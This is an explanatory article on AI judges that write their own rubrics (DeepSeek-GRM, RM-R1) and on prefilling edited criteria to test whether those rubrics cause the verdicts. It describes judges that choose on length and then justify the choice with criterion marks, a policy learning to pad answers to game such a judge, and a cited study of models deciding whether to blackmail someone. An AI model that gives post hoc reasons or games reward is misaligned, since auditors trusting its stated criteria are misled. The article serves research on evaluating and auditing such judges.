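# Editing an AI judge's self-written criteria to test whether they drive its verdicts

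## Judges that write their own criteria

A generative judge is a language model that reads a prompt and one or more responses, writes some text about them, and then gives a score or a preference. Developers use such judges to rank the output of other language models. They call a judge a generative reward model when its output serves as a training reward, so that another model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Scalar reward models, by contrast, return only a number. Some generative judges write their own criteria for each case before applying them. The edit test checks whether those criteria drive the verdict. An experimenter changes the criteria, leaves the prompt and the responses alone, and sees whether the verdict changes as the new criteria require.

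*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) prints one such judgement in full. The prompt was "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Response A was a bare list of eleven symptoms. Response B opened with a few sentences about the disease, listed seven symptoms with a line or two on each, and advised the reader to see a healthcare provider. The judge first wrote four weighted standards: accuracy (40%), comprehensiveness (30%), clarity and organization (20%) and helpfulness (10%). It explained briefly that accuracy came first because the question was medical. It then compared the responses on each standard, objecting under accuracy that two of A's symptoms, skin lesions and vision loss, are not typical of the disease. It favoured B on all four standards and chose B.

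Each of the four standards is a criterion, and together they form a rubric. This rubric is self-written because the judge produced it for this case, whereas people draft a human-written rubric and give it to the judge. The finding under each heading is a criterion mark, which can be a number, a yes-or-no answer or, as here, a comparison in prose. The final choice of B is the verdict, and everything the judge wrote before it is the rationale.

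Chen, Li and colleagues also print a second judgement of the same two responses, by a judge that had skipped the first stage of RM-R1's training. This judge chose A, using a rubric that covered relevance (40%), comprehensiveness (30%) and clarity (30%) but not accuracy. The missing criterion may have led it to reject B, but the two judges are different models with different training, and either difference could have changed the verdict regardless of the rubric.

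### Writing the criteria and scoring against them

A rubric can come from people, another model or the judge itself (*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, 2025). It also matters what the rubric's writer has seen. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the model that writes the rubric sees only the instruction, whereas the two judges described here, DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, read the responses first. This lets them tailor their criteria to the comparison, but they could also choose criteria that suit a response they already favour.

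Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM, whose main version has 27 billion parameters and starts from Google's Gemma-2-27B. They call the criteria "principles" and the assessment that follows a "critique". For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the judge first generates principles and then a critique that takes them as input:

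$$\{p_i\} \sim p_\theta(x,\{y_i\}), \qquad C \sim r_\theta(x,\{y_i\},\{p_i\}).$$

The subscript $\theta$ is the same in both places because one network writes the criteria and then the critique. A program then extracts each response's score, a whole number from 1 to 10, from the critique. The model writes these scores as text, and no program calculates them by multiplying marks by weights, so nothing guarantees that they reflect the weights.

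The judge writes only part of its rubric. The standard prompt supplies four general criteria (instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail, relevance) and instructs the judge to add weighted criteria specific to the query. If an experimenter edits only the specific criteria, the general ones still apply.

DeepSeek-GRM gains accuracy from repetition. Its operators run it several times on the same case, with some randomness and with the order of the responses shuffled, and add up the scores:

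$$S_i^{*}=\sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j},$$

where $S_{i,j}$ is the score of response $i$ in run $j$. Every run writes its own principles. In one printed example the prompt asks for a JavaScript function that computes a number sequence, and three runs score the two responses 8:8, 5:9 and 7:10. The totals are 20:27, and the second response wins, in line with the label. All three runs gave correctness of the calculation a weight of 40%. The first run ended in a tie after it reported an error in both programs, where the other two runs reported one only in the first program. What visibly separates the runs is the marking, much more than the criteria.

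Across four benchmarks, voting raised the judge's average score from 67.9 with one run to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with thirty-two. A second model, which Liu and colleagues call a meta RM, can rate each run's principles and critique so that only the better half of the runs count in the vote. This raised the score to 72.8. Voting makes it harder to trace a verdict to its criteria, because the total combines scores from several rubrics.

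RM-R1 chooses between two responses instead of scoring them. Its prompt tells the judge to first classify the task as "chat" or "reasoning". For chat tasks, which include safety questions, the judge writes a rubric with weights and a justification, compares the responses by quoting or summarizing each, and names a winner. For reasoning tasks, such as mathematics or code, the judge solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its own solution. So only the chat cases have a self-written rubric to edit.

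Some systems calculate the final score from the judge's marks on each criterion. In *SIGMA* (2026), the judge receives one criterion per call and is told to ignore every other quality of the response, and the reward is the mean of its yes-or-no marks. A judge could still base each mark on a general impression, but it could not reach a conclusion that contradicts its marks, whereas DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 can do both.

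### What the training rewards

Liu and colleagues found that principles selected for leading to correct verdicts helped untrained models more than principles those models wrote unaided. They designed Self-Principled Critique Tuning to train a judge to write better ones itself. In the first of its two stages, rejective fine-tuning, an existing model judges each training case three times. Liu and colleagues discard the attempts whose scores contradict the label, drop the cases the model gets right every time, and train the new judge to imitate the rest. Because the existing model fails on some cases, they also use a variant, hinted sampling, in which the prompt contains the right answer. They noticed that the resulting critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. The judge's initial training therefore included some rationales written with the answer in view, which may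 be only post hoc justifications, meaning that they support a verdict reached on other grounds.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The judge writes several rationales and verdicts for the same case, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the ones that earned more. For two or more responses the reward is

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the response labelled best gets strictly the highest score}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

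For a single response, the score has to equal the label, and nothing in the formula depends on the principles or the critique. Liu and colleagues use no format reward and instead rely on a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model to keep the output correctly formatted. That penalty constrains the rationale, but only by keeping it close to what the starting model would have written. Even the meta RM, which is meant to pick out good principles and critiques, was trained on labels that record whether the scores were correct.

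RM-R1 is also trained in two stages. For the first, distillation, Chen, Li and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write reasoned judgements for the judge to imitate. About a quarter of these were wrong, so they gave each wrong one to OpenAI's o3 along with the correct answer, and o3 wrote a rationale that led to it. Here too, part of the training material came from a model that knew the verdict in advance. This stage used about 8,700 examples for the versions built on ordinary instruction-tuned models.

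Chen, Li and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on 64,000 further examples, with a reward of +1 when the chosen response matched the label and −1 when it did not. Adding a reward for correct format made no significant difference to performance. They also trained judges without the distillation stage to measure the value of the rubric prompt. At 32 billion parameters, the instruction to write a rubric raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 89.5% to 90.1%. This result compares the accuracy of separately trained judges, so it does not show whether a judge's verdict depends on the rubric it writes.

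Both reinforcement-learning stages are cases of outcome-only training, which rewards a judge for a correct verdict and does not assess the content of its rationale. With $v$ for the verdict and $v^{*}$ for the label, the usual formula is

$$R_{\text{out}}=\mathbb{1}[v=v^{*}]=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v=v^{*}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Both recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts and divides by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 1/0 and +1/−1 have the same effect. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of supervision as the main one in generative reward modelling.

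*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that, under the reward formula, a judge can pick a winner on length or style and then mark every criterion in that response's favour. If the winner matches the label, the judge gets the full reward, even when the responses don't support some of the marks. A judge that reaches the same verdicts by actually working through its criteria gets the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't favour either judge, although other things might, such as habits learned by imitation or the fact that careful marking gets more verdicts right.

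### Good, consistent and causal criteria

People who ask whether a judge's criteria can be trusted may be asking whether the criteria are good, whether the verdict agrees with them, or whether they caused the verdict. Each question needs different evidence.

Whether criteria are good depends on the task. A rubric for a medical question is poor if it omits accuracy, regardless of how the judge uses it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) reports that automatically generated rubrics can reward answers that violate fixed limits on the evidence over honest ones. How often this happens is unclear, because the measured rate for the same answers and scores ranged from 33.3% to 75.6% depending on how the experimenters verified violations. Wang and colleagues judge quality by comparison with people. In one of their cases, the prompt asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters,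 and OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that the human expert preferred. o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, while o3-mini gave none and praised emoji and a heading that claimed compliance with the limit. This is strong evidence that a right verdict can come with bad reasons, but it is not evidence that o3's better reasons produced its verdict, because a model could give an expert's reasons and still choose on other grounds.

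A judge is self-consistent when its verdict agrees with its own unedited criteria and marks, which a reader can check from the text alone. DeepSeek-GRM fails this check in a case that Liu and colleagues print as an error. A user complained that some cryptocurrency prices were wrong. The first response admitted that it had no access to live data and explained how to find the prices, while the second supplied a table of new ones. The judge gave 30% of the weight to the accuracy of real-time prices and 15% to updating the table, and marked the second response well on both. It marked the first response well on guidance (20%) and clarity (15%), and found that both responses satisfied two further criteria worth 10% each. Adding up the weights gives roughly 55 for the first response and 65 for the second, but the judge scored the first 7 and the second 5. The sum is crude because the marks are in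 words. Still, a plausible reason to prefer the first response is that it was candid about what it could not know, and the rubric had no criterion for that.

It is harder to tell whether the criteria caused the verdict, because a judge can write good criteria and reach a verdict that agrees with them without using them. Suppose a judge that always prefers the longer response is given the sickle-cell question, where response B is longer. It writes the same sensible rubric as before, with accuracy at 40%, objects to the same two items in A, favours B under every heading and chooses B. A judge that used its rubric would have produced the same text. If the criteria are then replaced with a single one, that the better answer is the one with the fewest words, the judge that prefers length still chooses B, while the judge that uses its rubric switches to A.

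A judge may write criteria before its verdict without using them. A language model generates each word from all the words before it, so the criteria are available when the judge reaches its verdict. But so are the prompt and both responses, and the model may rely on those instead. Chen, Li and colleagues describe RM-R1 as faithful to its own rubrics, based on reading its output. That evidence supports the claim that its verdicts are consistent with its rubrics, but leaves open whether the rubrics caused the verdicts.

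Whether a judge's criteria drive its verdicts matters to anyone who uses the rubric as a means of control, though it may matter little to someone who only wants accurate verdicts. Liu and colleagues suggest that principles could be written ahead of time and stored as an interface for later critiques, and that the principles on which a model loses comparisons could serve as a readable record of its weaknesses. The survey of reward models likewise counts explicit criteria as an aid to auditing. Both uses assume that the criteria have some influence on the verdict. Suppose a developer notices that a model in training has begun to pad its answers, and adds a criterion against padding to the judge's rubric. If the judge bases its verdicts on its criteria, concise answers will start to earn more reward. But if it favors length, the model will keep learning to write longer answers, even though the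 judge may cite the new criterion when it marks them.

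## How the edit test works and what it can measure

A judge that uses its criteria and one that merely prefers longer answers can write the same rationale, but their verdicts would differ if the criteria changed. The edit test relies on that difference and is based on causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of interventions.

### Two routes to a verdict

Let $X$ be the input (the prompt and the responses), $M$ the criteria and marks that the judge writes, and $Y$ its verdict. Influence can pass from $X$ to $Y$ in two ways:

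$$X \longrightarrow M \longrightarrow Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad X \longrightarrow Y.$$

A judge that uses its rubric takes the first route, and one that only prefers longer answers takes the second. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) uses this picture and calls $M$ a mediator, meaning something through which a cause has its effect.

Comparing different cases cannot show which route a judge took, because when the criteria differ from one case to the next, so do the responses. The experimenter therefore sets the criteria by hand. Causal inference writes this as $do(M=M^{*})$, where $M^{*}$ is the edited text. It removes the arrow from $X$ to $M$ and leaves the rest of the picture alone:

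$$M^{*} \longrightarrow Y \longleftarrow X.$$

Since $X$ is the same before and after, a change in $Y$ beyond random variation must come from the change in $M$.

The edit test is easy to run on a language model, because the model continues whatever text it has. The experimenter sends the original prompt again, places the edited text at the start of the judge's answer, and lets the judge continue, a technique known as prefilling. In an example from Somov and colleagues, a student had explained why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. The judge, Qwen-3 8B, received a checklist of eight items with the question, marked seven of them "True" and gave a grade of 7. The experimenters changed one of the seven to "False" and inserted the edited checklist up to the words "Final grade". The judge completed the line with 6, as the edited checklist required. Because the checklist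 was supplied with the question, this edit changed the judge's marks but not the criteria.

A judge with a self-written rubric goes through one more step, marking the responses against its criteria before it gives a verdict. The marks have to depend on the responses, but they can also depend on a general preference for one response. Whether the test catches this depends on whether the experimenter edits the marks or the criteria. A judge that picks its favourite first and then marks every criterion in that response's favour may still pass if the experimenter edits the marks and asks only for the verdict, because its verdict may well follow whatever marks it is given. The same judge will probably fail if the experimenter edits the criteria and lets it write new marks, because it will mark its favourite highly under the new criteria too.

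### The edits and the verdicts they predict

Suppose a judge has written three criteria for responses A and B and marked both responses from 1 to 10:

| Criterion | Weight | Mark for A | Mark for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Brevity | 0.3 | 4 | 9 |
| Tone | 0.2 | 6 | 7 |
| Weighted total | | 6.9 | 7.6 |

B wins. If the experimenter deletes brevity, the remaining weights add up to 0.7, and dividing by 0.7 rescales them:

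$$S_A=\frac{0.5\cdot 9+0.2\cdot 6}{0.7}\approx 8.1,\qquad S_B=\frac{0.5\cdot 7+0.2\cdot 7}{0.7}=7.0.$$

Now A wins, so the predicted verdict is A. If the experimenter deletes tone instead, the remaining weights add up to 0.8 and B still wins, by about 7.8 to 7.1. Deleting accuracy, which has the most weight, increases B's lead. A judge that follows this rubric perfectly will therefore change its verdict after only one of the three deletions. Someone who deleted a criterion at random and expected the verdict to change would, two times out of three, wrongly conclude that the judge ignores its rubric.

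The same arithmetic gives predictions for other edits.

| Edit | Total for A | Total for B | Predicted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase any criterion | 6.9 | 7.6 | B |
| Delete brevity | 8.1 | 7.0 | A |
| Delete tone | 7.1 | 7.8 | B |
| Delete accuracy | 4.8 | 8.2 | B |
| Reverse brevity | 7.8 | 5.5 | A |
| Reverse tone | 6.7 | 7.0 | B |
| Move 0.1 of weight from brevity to accuracy | 7.4 | 7.4 | tie |
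| Move 0.2 of weight from brevity to accuracy | 7.9 | 7.2 | A |

Paraphrasing a criterion changes its wording but keeps its meaning, so it should not change the judge's verdict. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) paraphrased the reasoning that models write before an answer, and in a separate experiment added mistakes to it. *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024) used paraphrases to test whether an answer survives harmless variation, and mistakes to test whether the answer depends on the reasoning. The edit test for judges uses two kinds of edit for the same purposes, but it changes a criterion's meaning instead of adding a mistake.

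A reversal turns a criterion into its opposite. The table is based on the assumption that this also reverses the marks, so a 4 becomes a 7 and a 9 becomes a 2. But real criteria can have more than one opposite. The opposite of "the answer should be brief" could be "the answer should be long" or "the answer need not be brief", and the second amounts to deleting the criterion. An experimenter has to choose one before predicting the verdict.

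Reweighting keeps every criterion and changes only how much each one counts. An experimenter can use it to calculate where the verdict should change. If accuracy and tone keep their ratio of 5 to 2, A overtakes B once the weight on brevity falls below about 0.19. The experimenter can then lower that weight in small steps and see whether the judge switches near that point. A judge that reacts only to the presence of a strange criterion is unlikely to switch there.

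The most drastic edit replaces the rubric with one from another case. To predict the verdict, someone must first mark both responses under the new rubric, and some of its criteria may not apply. For a medical question, a rubric from another medical question may fit well enough to give a predicted verdict, but a rubric from a programming task would only show whether the judge notices that the content has changed.

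Whenever an edit introduces a new standard, the responses need new marks, which should come from outside the run being tested. People can supply them, or a separate judge can mark one criterion at a time, as SIGMA's judge does, without being told which response originally won. If the marks come from the edited run, a judge that adjusts its marks to support the response it favours will appear to follow the new criteria.

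### Scoring the test

For case $i$, let $M_i$ be the judge's own criteria and marks, $Y_i$ its verdict, and $g(M_i)$ the verdict that the criteria and marks imply. A star denotes the same quantity after the edit. Over $N$ cases,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{flip rate} &= \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[Y_i^{*}\neq Y_i],\\
\text{self-consistency} &= \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[Y_i=g(M_i)],\\
\text{intervention faithfulness} &= \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[Y_i^{*}=g(M_i^{*})],\\
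\text{joint score} &= \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[Y_i=g(M_i)\ \text{and}\ Y_i^{*}=g(M_i^{*})].
\end{aligned}
$$

The flip rate is the easiest measure to collect because it needs no predicted verdict, but this also makes it the hardest to interpret. When tone is deleted, even a faithful judge has a flip rate of zero. If a judge gives numerical grades, a change from 7 to 3 counts as a flip even when the edited marks imply a 6.

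Testing self-consistency requires no edit, and DeepSeek-GRM is not the only judge to fail the test. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict with that list available. They often chose one side even though they had just listed evidence for the other.

A judge can score well on intervention faithfulness without responding to the edit. Suppose its marks favour A but it chooses B, and the edit then makes the marks favour B. If the judge chooses B again, its verdict agrees with the edited marks even though they may not have influenced it. Somov and colleagues exclude such cases with the joint score, which they call strong faithfulness. In a hypothetical set of 100 verdicts, if 80 are self-consistent and 60 are faithful after the edit, the joint score can be anywhere from 40 to 60, depending on how many are both. Even the joint score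 is uninformative for edits that should leave the verdict unchanged, because a judge that ignores its rubric passes those too. It should therefore count only cases in which the edit changes the predicted verdict, and the others should be reported separately.

All four measures treat the verdict as all or nothing, and an edit can shift a judge without tipping it. *C2* (2026) measures such shifts for whole rubrics. With $c$ for the prompt and responses, $r$ for a rubric and $l$ for the correct label, it calculates

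$$\Delta = p(l\mid c,r)-p(l\mid c),$$

the change in the probability of the correct verdict when the judge receives the rubric. The rubrics came from the base model and the judge was a trained version, so writer and reader were not quite the same model. For an edit test, the verdict of interest would be the predicted one instead of the correct one. In the worked example, deleting accuracy widens B's lead from 0.7 to 3.4 points, and a judge that follows its rubric would be expected to choose B with more confidence, although the verdict stays the same.

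*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) reads the probability of each verdict directly from the single word, A or B, that its judges produce. This works less well for judges that write a rationale first. Once such a judge has written that B is clearer and more accurate, the probability of B is close to 1, even if the verdict was uncertain before the rationale. That uncertainty appears as variation between rationales, so the experimenter has to sample several continuations of each edited text and count the verdicts.

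For judges that give grades, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EDIT*, use a ratio. They change an exam's mark scheme in a way that lets them calculate exactly how the correct grade should change, and divide the change in the judge's grade by the change in the correct one:

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{|\Delta\,\text{predicted grade}|}{|\Delta\,\text{correct grade}|}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the judge followed the edit exactly, and a ratio of 0.3 means it moved 30% of the way. Doubling the value of every point leaves a grade of zero unchanged, so Wu and colleagues report the share of zeros separately and calculate the ratio on the remaining grades. They average the distance from 1 instead of the ratio, because if a judge moves too far after some edits and too little after others, its ratios could average out to 1.

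### Subtracting the noise

Some verdicts change after any edit, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The paraphrase gives an estimate of how many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of verdicts move to the predicted verdict after a reversal and that 12% make the same move after a paraphrase. The excess is

$$40\%-12\%=28\ \text{percentage points},$$

and this is the part that can be credited to the change of meaning. Without the subtraction, a very unstable judge would look responsive. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed criteria that clinicians had written but report no paraphrase baseline, so some of the verdicts that moved in their experiment might have moved after a mere rewording.

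It helps to apply both edits to the same cases. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, the verdict changes only after the reversal in 33, only after the paraphrase in 5, after both in 7 and after neither in 55. These numbers, also invented, again give 40% for the reversal and 12% for the paraphrase. The exact McNemar test sets aside the 62 cases with the same result under both edits. For the other 38, it calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 33 to 5 if each case were equally likely to go either way, which is about four in a million. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) uses this test to compare versions of a rubric. It also never shows a judge two versions of the same output in one batch, so the judge can't compare them.

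The paraphrase must change about as much text as the reversal does. If the reversal alters one sentence and the paraphrase rewrites the whole rubric, the baseline will probably be too high. Rewording can also do harm. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of models on problems that the models had already solved correctly. Paraphrasing made the models less accurate. It tended to remove expressions of doubt such as "wait", which often come before a model catches its own mistake. A paraphrased rationale may disturb a judge in a similar way. Subtracting the paraphrase rate would then remove more than noise and understate the effect of the criteria.

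Rerunning the judge without any edit shows how much of the paraphrase rate comes from random sampling. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reran its judges on some of the same cases and counted identical verdicts. If a judge changes 10% of its verdicts on a repeat and 12% after a paraphrase, the wording has little effect. With random sampling turned off, few verdicts will change on a repeat, but the judge may still be sensitive to wording, so experimenters still need the paraphrase.

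### When the verdict stays the same

If the verdict doesn't change after an edit, the judge may have ignored its criteria, but there are other possible explanations.

Deleting one criterion may not change the predicted verdict, because several criteria may favour the same response. In RM-R1's sickle-cell judgement, all four standards favoured B, so any one of them would still predict B if the other three were deleted. Only reversing a criterion, adding a new one or swapping the rubric could change the prediction to A. Such agreement may be common in self-written rubrics, because a judge that has already seen the responses can choose criteria that all favour the same one. An experimenter should therefore calculate the predicted verdict for every case and expect to discard many single deletions.

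The judge may also accept the edited marks but combine them incorrectly, especially if the weights are awkward. Somov and colleagues tested this by giving their models a tool that calculated the grade from a list of marks, which removed most of the failures. If a model passes on the edited marks and the grade comes out right, arithmetic was at least part of the problem. But a model that only has to copy a list no longer decides the verdict, so it can't follow its own preference. Success with the tool therefore shows that the model can read the edited marks, but not whether it would have relied on them when deciding for itself. Easier sums, such as those with equal weights and whole numbers, would test the arithmetic while leaving the decision to the model.

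A judge may reject edited text that it would hardly ever have written itself. A rubric that it could easily have written leads to the same continuation whoever wrote it, because an ordinary language model predicts the next word from the text so far and has no label for inserted words. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing, for instance, doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning of models that had to decide whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the decision, and neither did sentences taken from other models or from the same model's reasoning on another run. When they instead let the model generate many possible next sentences and kept ones with the desired meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some instances the blackmail stopped altogether. An experimenter who had tried only handwritten edits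 would have concluded that these sentences hardly mattered.

The same method would work for some edits to a rubric. The experimenter can have the judge write its rubric many times for the same case and select the rubrics that omit brevity, instead of deleting brevity by hand. This is a fair experiment because, with the input fixed, only chance determines which rubric the judge writes. But the method cannot produce rubrics that the judge would practically never write, which probably include one that demands the longest possible answer.

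A judge may disregard an inserted rubric that conflicts with its usual preference, even if the rubric copies its style. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted opinions into models' answers, such as a preference for blockbuster games in a model that reliably preferred indie games. The models often returned to their usual answer without reporting that anything was wrong. An unfamiliar style mainly made them more likely to identify the text as foreign, while a conflict with their usual preference mainly made them return to it. As a control, the study also inserted text that argued for the model's usual answer. The same control for a judge would be a handwritten rubric that favours the response it has already chosen. If its verdicts become erratic even then, the insertion itself is disrupting them.

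A judge sometimes has good reason to ignore an edited criterion. von Recum and colleagues found that models usually recovered from errors inserted into their reasoning and still solved the problem. A judge whose criterion has been edited to favour inaccurate answers may likewise treat the edit as a mistake and judge as before. Reversing a criterion that favours brevity is a better test than reversing one that favours accuracy, because a reasonable person could want a long answer.

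Parts of the old rubric may also remain in the judge's context. If the experimenter edits the criteria but leaves the original marks and comments below them, the judge has two conflicting sets of instructions, and the comments may be the more specific. The experimenter can avoid this by deleting everything after the edit and having the judge write it again. Text before the edit also matters, such as the general criteria in DeepSeek-GRM's prompt, and an experimenter who edits RM-R1's weights would also have to edit its justification for them. A deleted idea can also reappear in the new text. Macar and colleagues removed sentences from a model's reasoning and found that the model often expressed the same idea later, so they kept regenerating the text until the idea stayed away. They call the number of attempts this takes the idea's resilience. Similarly, a judge whose brevity criterion was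 deleted may still write under "tone" that B is pleasantly short. Unless someone checks the new rationales for deleted ideas, the experimenter will mistake a failed deletion for evidence that the judge ignores its rubric.

### When the verdict changes

A verdict can flip because strange text confuses the judge. With no clear basis for a choice, the judge may fall back on a habit such as picking the response it saw first. Running each case with the responses in both orders exposes this habit, because a judge that relies on position will pick the same slot both times instead of the response that best fits the new criteria. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* runs every case in both response orders with three versions of the instructions, for six conditions in total. Its judges write no rationale, but the same design would suit an edit test equally well.

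The judge may also follow inserted text because it follows most text. Somov and colleagues tried prompts which warned that someone might have altered the checklist and told the model to trust it over the original material. The strongest version said that only compliance with the checklist counted. A verdict that changes only under such a prompt is weak evidence of how the judge normally behaves. The marks the judge gives before its verdict are a better check. If the brevity criterion is reversed, a judge that applies it should mark A up for being long and B down for being short, in proportion to their actual lengths. A judge that has only inferred that A should now win may raise A's marks on every criterion, including tone.

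If a developer adds a criterion against padding and the judge follows it, that is a good result for the developer. It isn't enough for an auditor who reads the original rubric to learn why B won, because a judge can follow a new rubric even if its original verdict didn't depend on the old one.

Suppose a judge prefers B because B is shorter, and would choose it even without a rubric. The judge writes a rubric in which brevity counts for 30%, then chooses B. When the experimenter reverses the brevity criterion, the judge follows the edited rubric and chooses A. This shows that written criteria can overrule the judge's preference, but it doesn't show that the original criteria were necessary for the verdict, since they agreed with that preference. To test whether they were necessary, the experimenter can remove the whole rubric and ask for a verdict again. If the judge still chooses B, it didn't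 need the original rubric to reach that verdict.

Removing or reversing the criteria can't show whether the judge chose them to suit a response it already favoured. If the judge actually applies those criteria, either edit might still change the verdict. To test for this, the experimenter would have to change what the judge sees while it writes the criteria, for example by showing it only the prompt.

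### A matched comparison

An excess of 28 points is hard to interpret by itself. It could be low because training on correct verdicts taught the judge to ignore its rubric, or because all judges of that size respond weakly to criteria of any kind. Finding out requires a comparison that keeps the cases and edits the same but varies who wrote the rubric (the judge or a person) and how the judge was trained. One judge is untrained and serves as the baseline, a second is trained only on outcomes, and a third is trained on rationales whose content someone has supplied or checked. All three should start from the same model, and the two trained judges should see the same training cases. The outcome-only judge should also skip imitation training, as some versions of RM-R1 did, because imitation would teach it habits from someone else's rationales.

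The results might look like this. Each number is the excess over the paraphrase baseline in percentage points, and all of them are invented.

| Judge | Self-written rubric | Human-written rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28 | 34 | −6 |
| Outcome-only training | 15 | 33 | −18 |
| Supervised rationales | 27 | 34 | −7 |

Here outcome-only training has widened the gap between the two kinds of rubric from 6 points to 18. That would suggest that the judge still follows criteria it gets from people but now relies less on its own. If both numbers in the second row had fallen to 15, the training would instead have made the judge less responsive to criteria in general.

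Wu and colleagues come closest to this design. Their three graders all start from Qwen3-8B and mark school biology answers against official mark schemes. The first has no extra training. The second has outcome-only reinforcement learning, which gives more reward the closer its grade is to the correct one. The third learns to imitate rationales whose faulty steps the model repaired after seeing the correct grade and a checklist. Averaged over six edits to the mark scheme, the distance from a perfect ratio of 1 was 0.412 for the grader with no extra training, 0.402 for the outcome-only grader and 0.285 for the grader trained on repaired rationales. Most of the difference came from edits that changed the value of each point. When every point counted double, the non-zero grades moved only 11%, 9% and 29% as far as they should have, respectively.

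These results suggest that outcome-only training did little to change how closely the grader followed the scheme. However, the results have no margins of error, and the graders with and without repaired rationales were also trained differently, as one imitated text and the other learned from rewards. The edits changed only how many marks a level or point was worth, not what counted as a good answer. People wrote all the schemes, so there are no results for self-written rubrics.

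Filling in that column fairly is hard because rubrics written by people and by judges differ in more than authorship, including in quality. *C2* found that good self-generated rubrics raised a judge's accuracy, while poor ones lowered it below what the judge achieved with no rubric. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) altered responses and compared how their scores changed on expert and model-generated rubrics. Responses made bad enough to fail one kind of rubric also lost many marks on the other. But improving responses until they met every criterion in the generated rubric significantly raised their expert-rubric scores for only one of the rubric-writing models, by 11%. Two rubrics that differ in this way could produce different flip rates even if the judge uses both in exactly the same way. To make the comparison fairer, people could rate the rubrics without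 knowing who wrote them, and the experimenter could then pair rubrics with similar ratings and similar predicted margins between the responses.

Swapping rubrics between the judges separates rubric quality from authorship more directly. The untrained judge uses the rubrics that the outcome-only judge wrote, and the outcome-only judge uses the untrained judge's. If edits to the same rubrics barely change either judge's verdicts, the rubrics are the likely cause. If this happens only with the outcome-only judge, its training is the more likely cause.

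Each criterion in a long rubric usually carries less weight, so deleting one of twelve criteria is less likely to change the verdict than deleting one of three. A longer rubric also gives the judge more inserted text to read. When comparing human-written and self-written rubrics, the edits should therefore affect the same share of the total weight and a similar number of words. The rubrics should also appear in the same place. Human-written rubrics are normally in the prompt and self-written ones in the judge's answer, and a model may treat a user's instruction differently from a sentence it appears to have written itself.

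The remaining difference between the human-written and self-written rubrics is what the writer had seen. A person may have written a rubric from the prompt alone, whereas RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM read the responses first. If reading them makes all the criteria in a rubric more likely to favour the same response, the self-written column would have fewer flips even if the judge followed every rubric exactly. To remove this difference, either the people must read both responses before writing, or the judge must write its rubric before seeing them. Running the comparison both ways would also show how much a judge's rubric depends on having seen the responses.

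## Editing the checklist a model has just filled in

The silicon example, in which one changed mark lowered a grade from 7 to 6, comes from an experiment that Somov and colleagues ran on RiceChem, a set of 1,233 student answers to college chemistry questions. For each answer, the judge received the exam question, the student's text and a checklist of six to eight items. It was instructed to copy every item word for word, mark each one True or False, and give a grade equal to the number of items marked True. The judge therefore decided only the marks and the grade. Editing the marks tests only the step from marks to verdict, not how a judge chooses its criteria or whether it applies them when it marks a response.

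In the silicon case, the student had explained how an electron's potential energy relates to the energy needed to remove it, and the official marks gave credit for this. Somov and colleagues changed that mark to False, and the judge, Qwen-3 8B, gave a grade of 6. A judge that reread the student's text would still have given a 7, so the 6 suggests that Qwen-3 8B took the total from the checklist.

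This is a counterfactual edit, which puts an error into a correct checklist. If the judge's checklist was already wrong, Somov and colleagues made a correction instead, replacing the whole checklist with the official one. The correction they print is for a weaker answer to the same question. Qwen-3 8B marked four items True and gave a grade of 6. When the experimenters inserted the official checklist, which had only two items marked True, the judge gave a 2. Under the counting rule in the prompt, four True items should earn a 4, so only the second grade matched its checklist, although Somov and colleagues describe the original checklist as supporting a 6. By that rule, the case counts towards intervention faithfulness but not towards the joint score, which requires agreement both before and after the edit.

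### Twelve models on four tasks

The same study covers three tasks besides grading. In AVeriTeC (178 claims), the model answers up to seven yes-or-no questions about a claim, each supplied with an explanation, and declares the claim supported or refuted. The edits flip some of its answers. In TabFact (1,252 statements), the model writes a query, a formal expression that checks a statement against a table, and then gives the result. The edits swap columns or operators in the query. In CRUXEval (788 short Python functions), the model lists each variable's value line by line and predicts the output. The edits change one of the values.

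A TabFact query is the closest of these to a self-written criterion. The model writes a query that defines what would make the statement true, then has to apply the edited version to the table. But a query has one correct result, whereas competent judges can disagree about whether an answer is clear.

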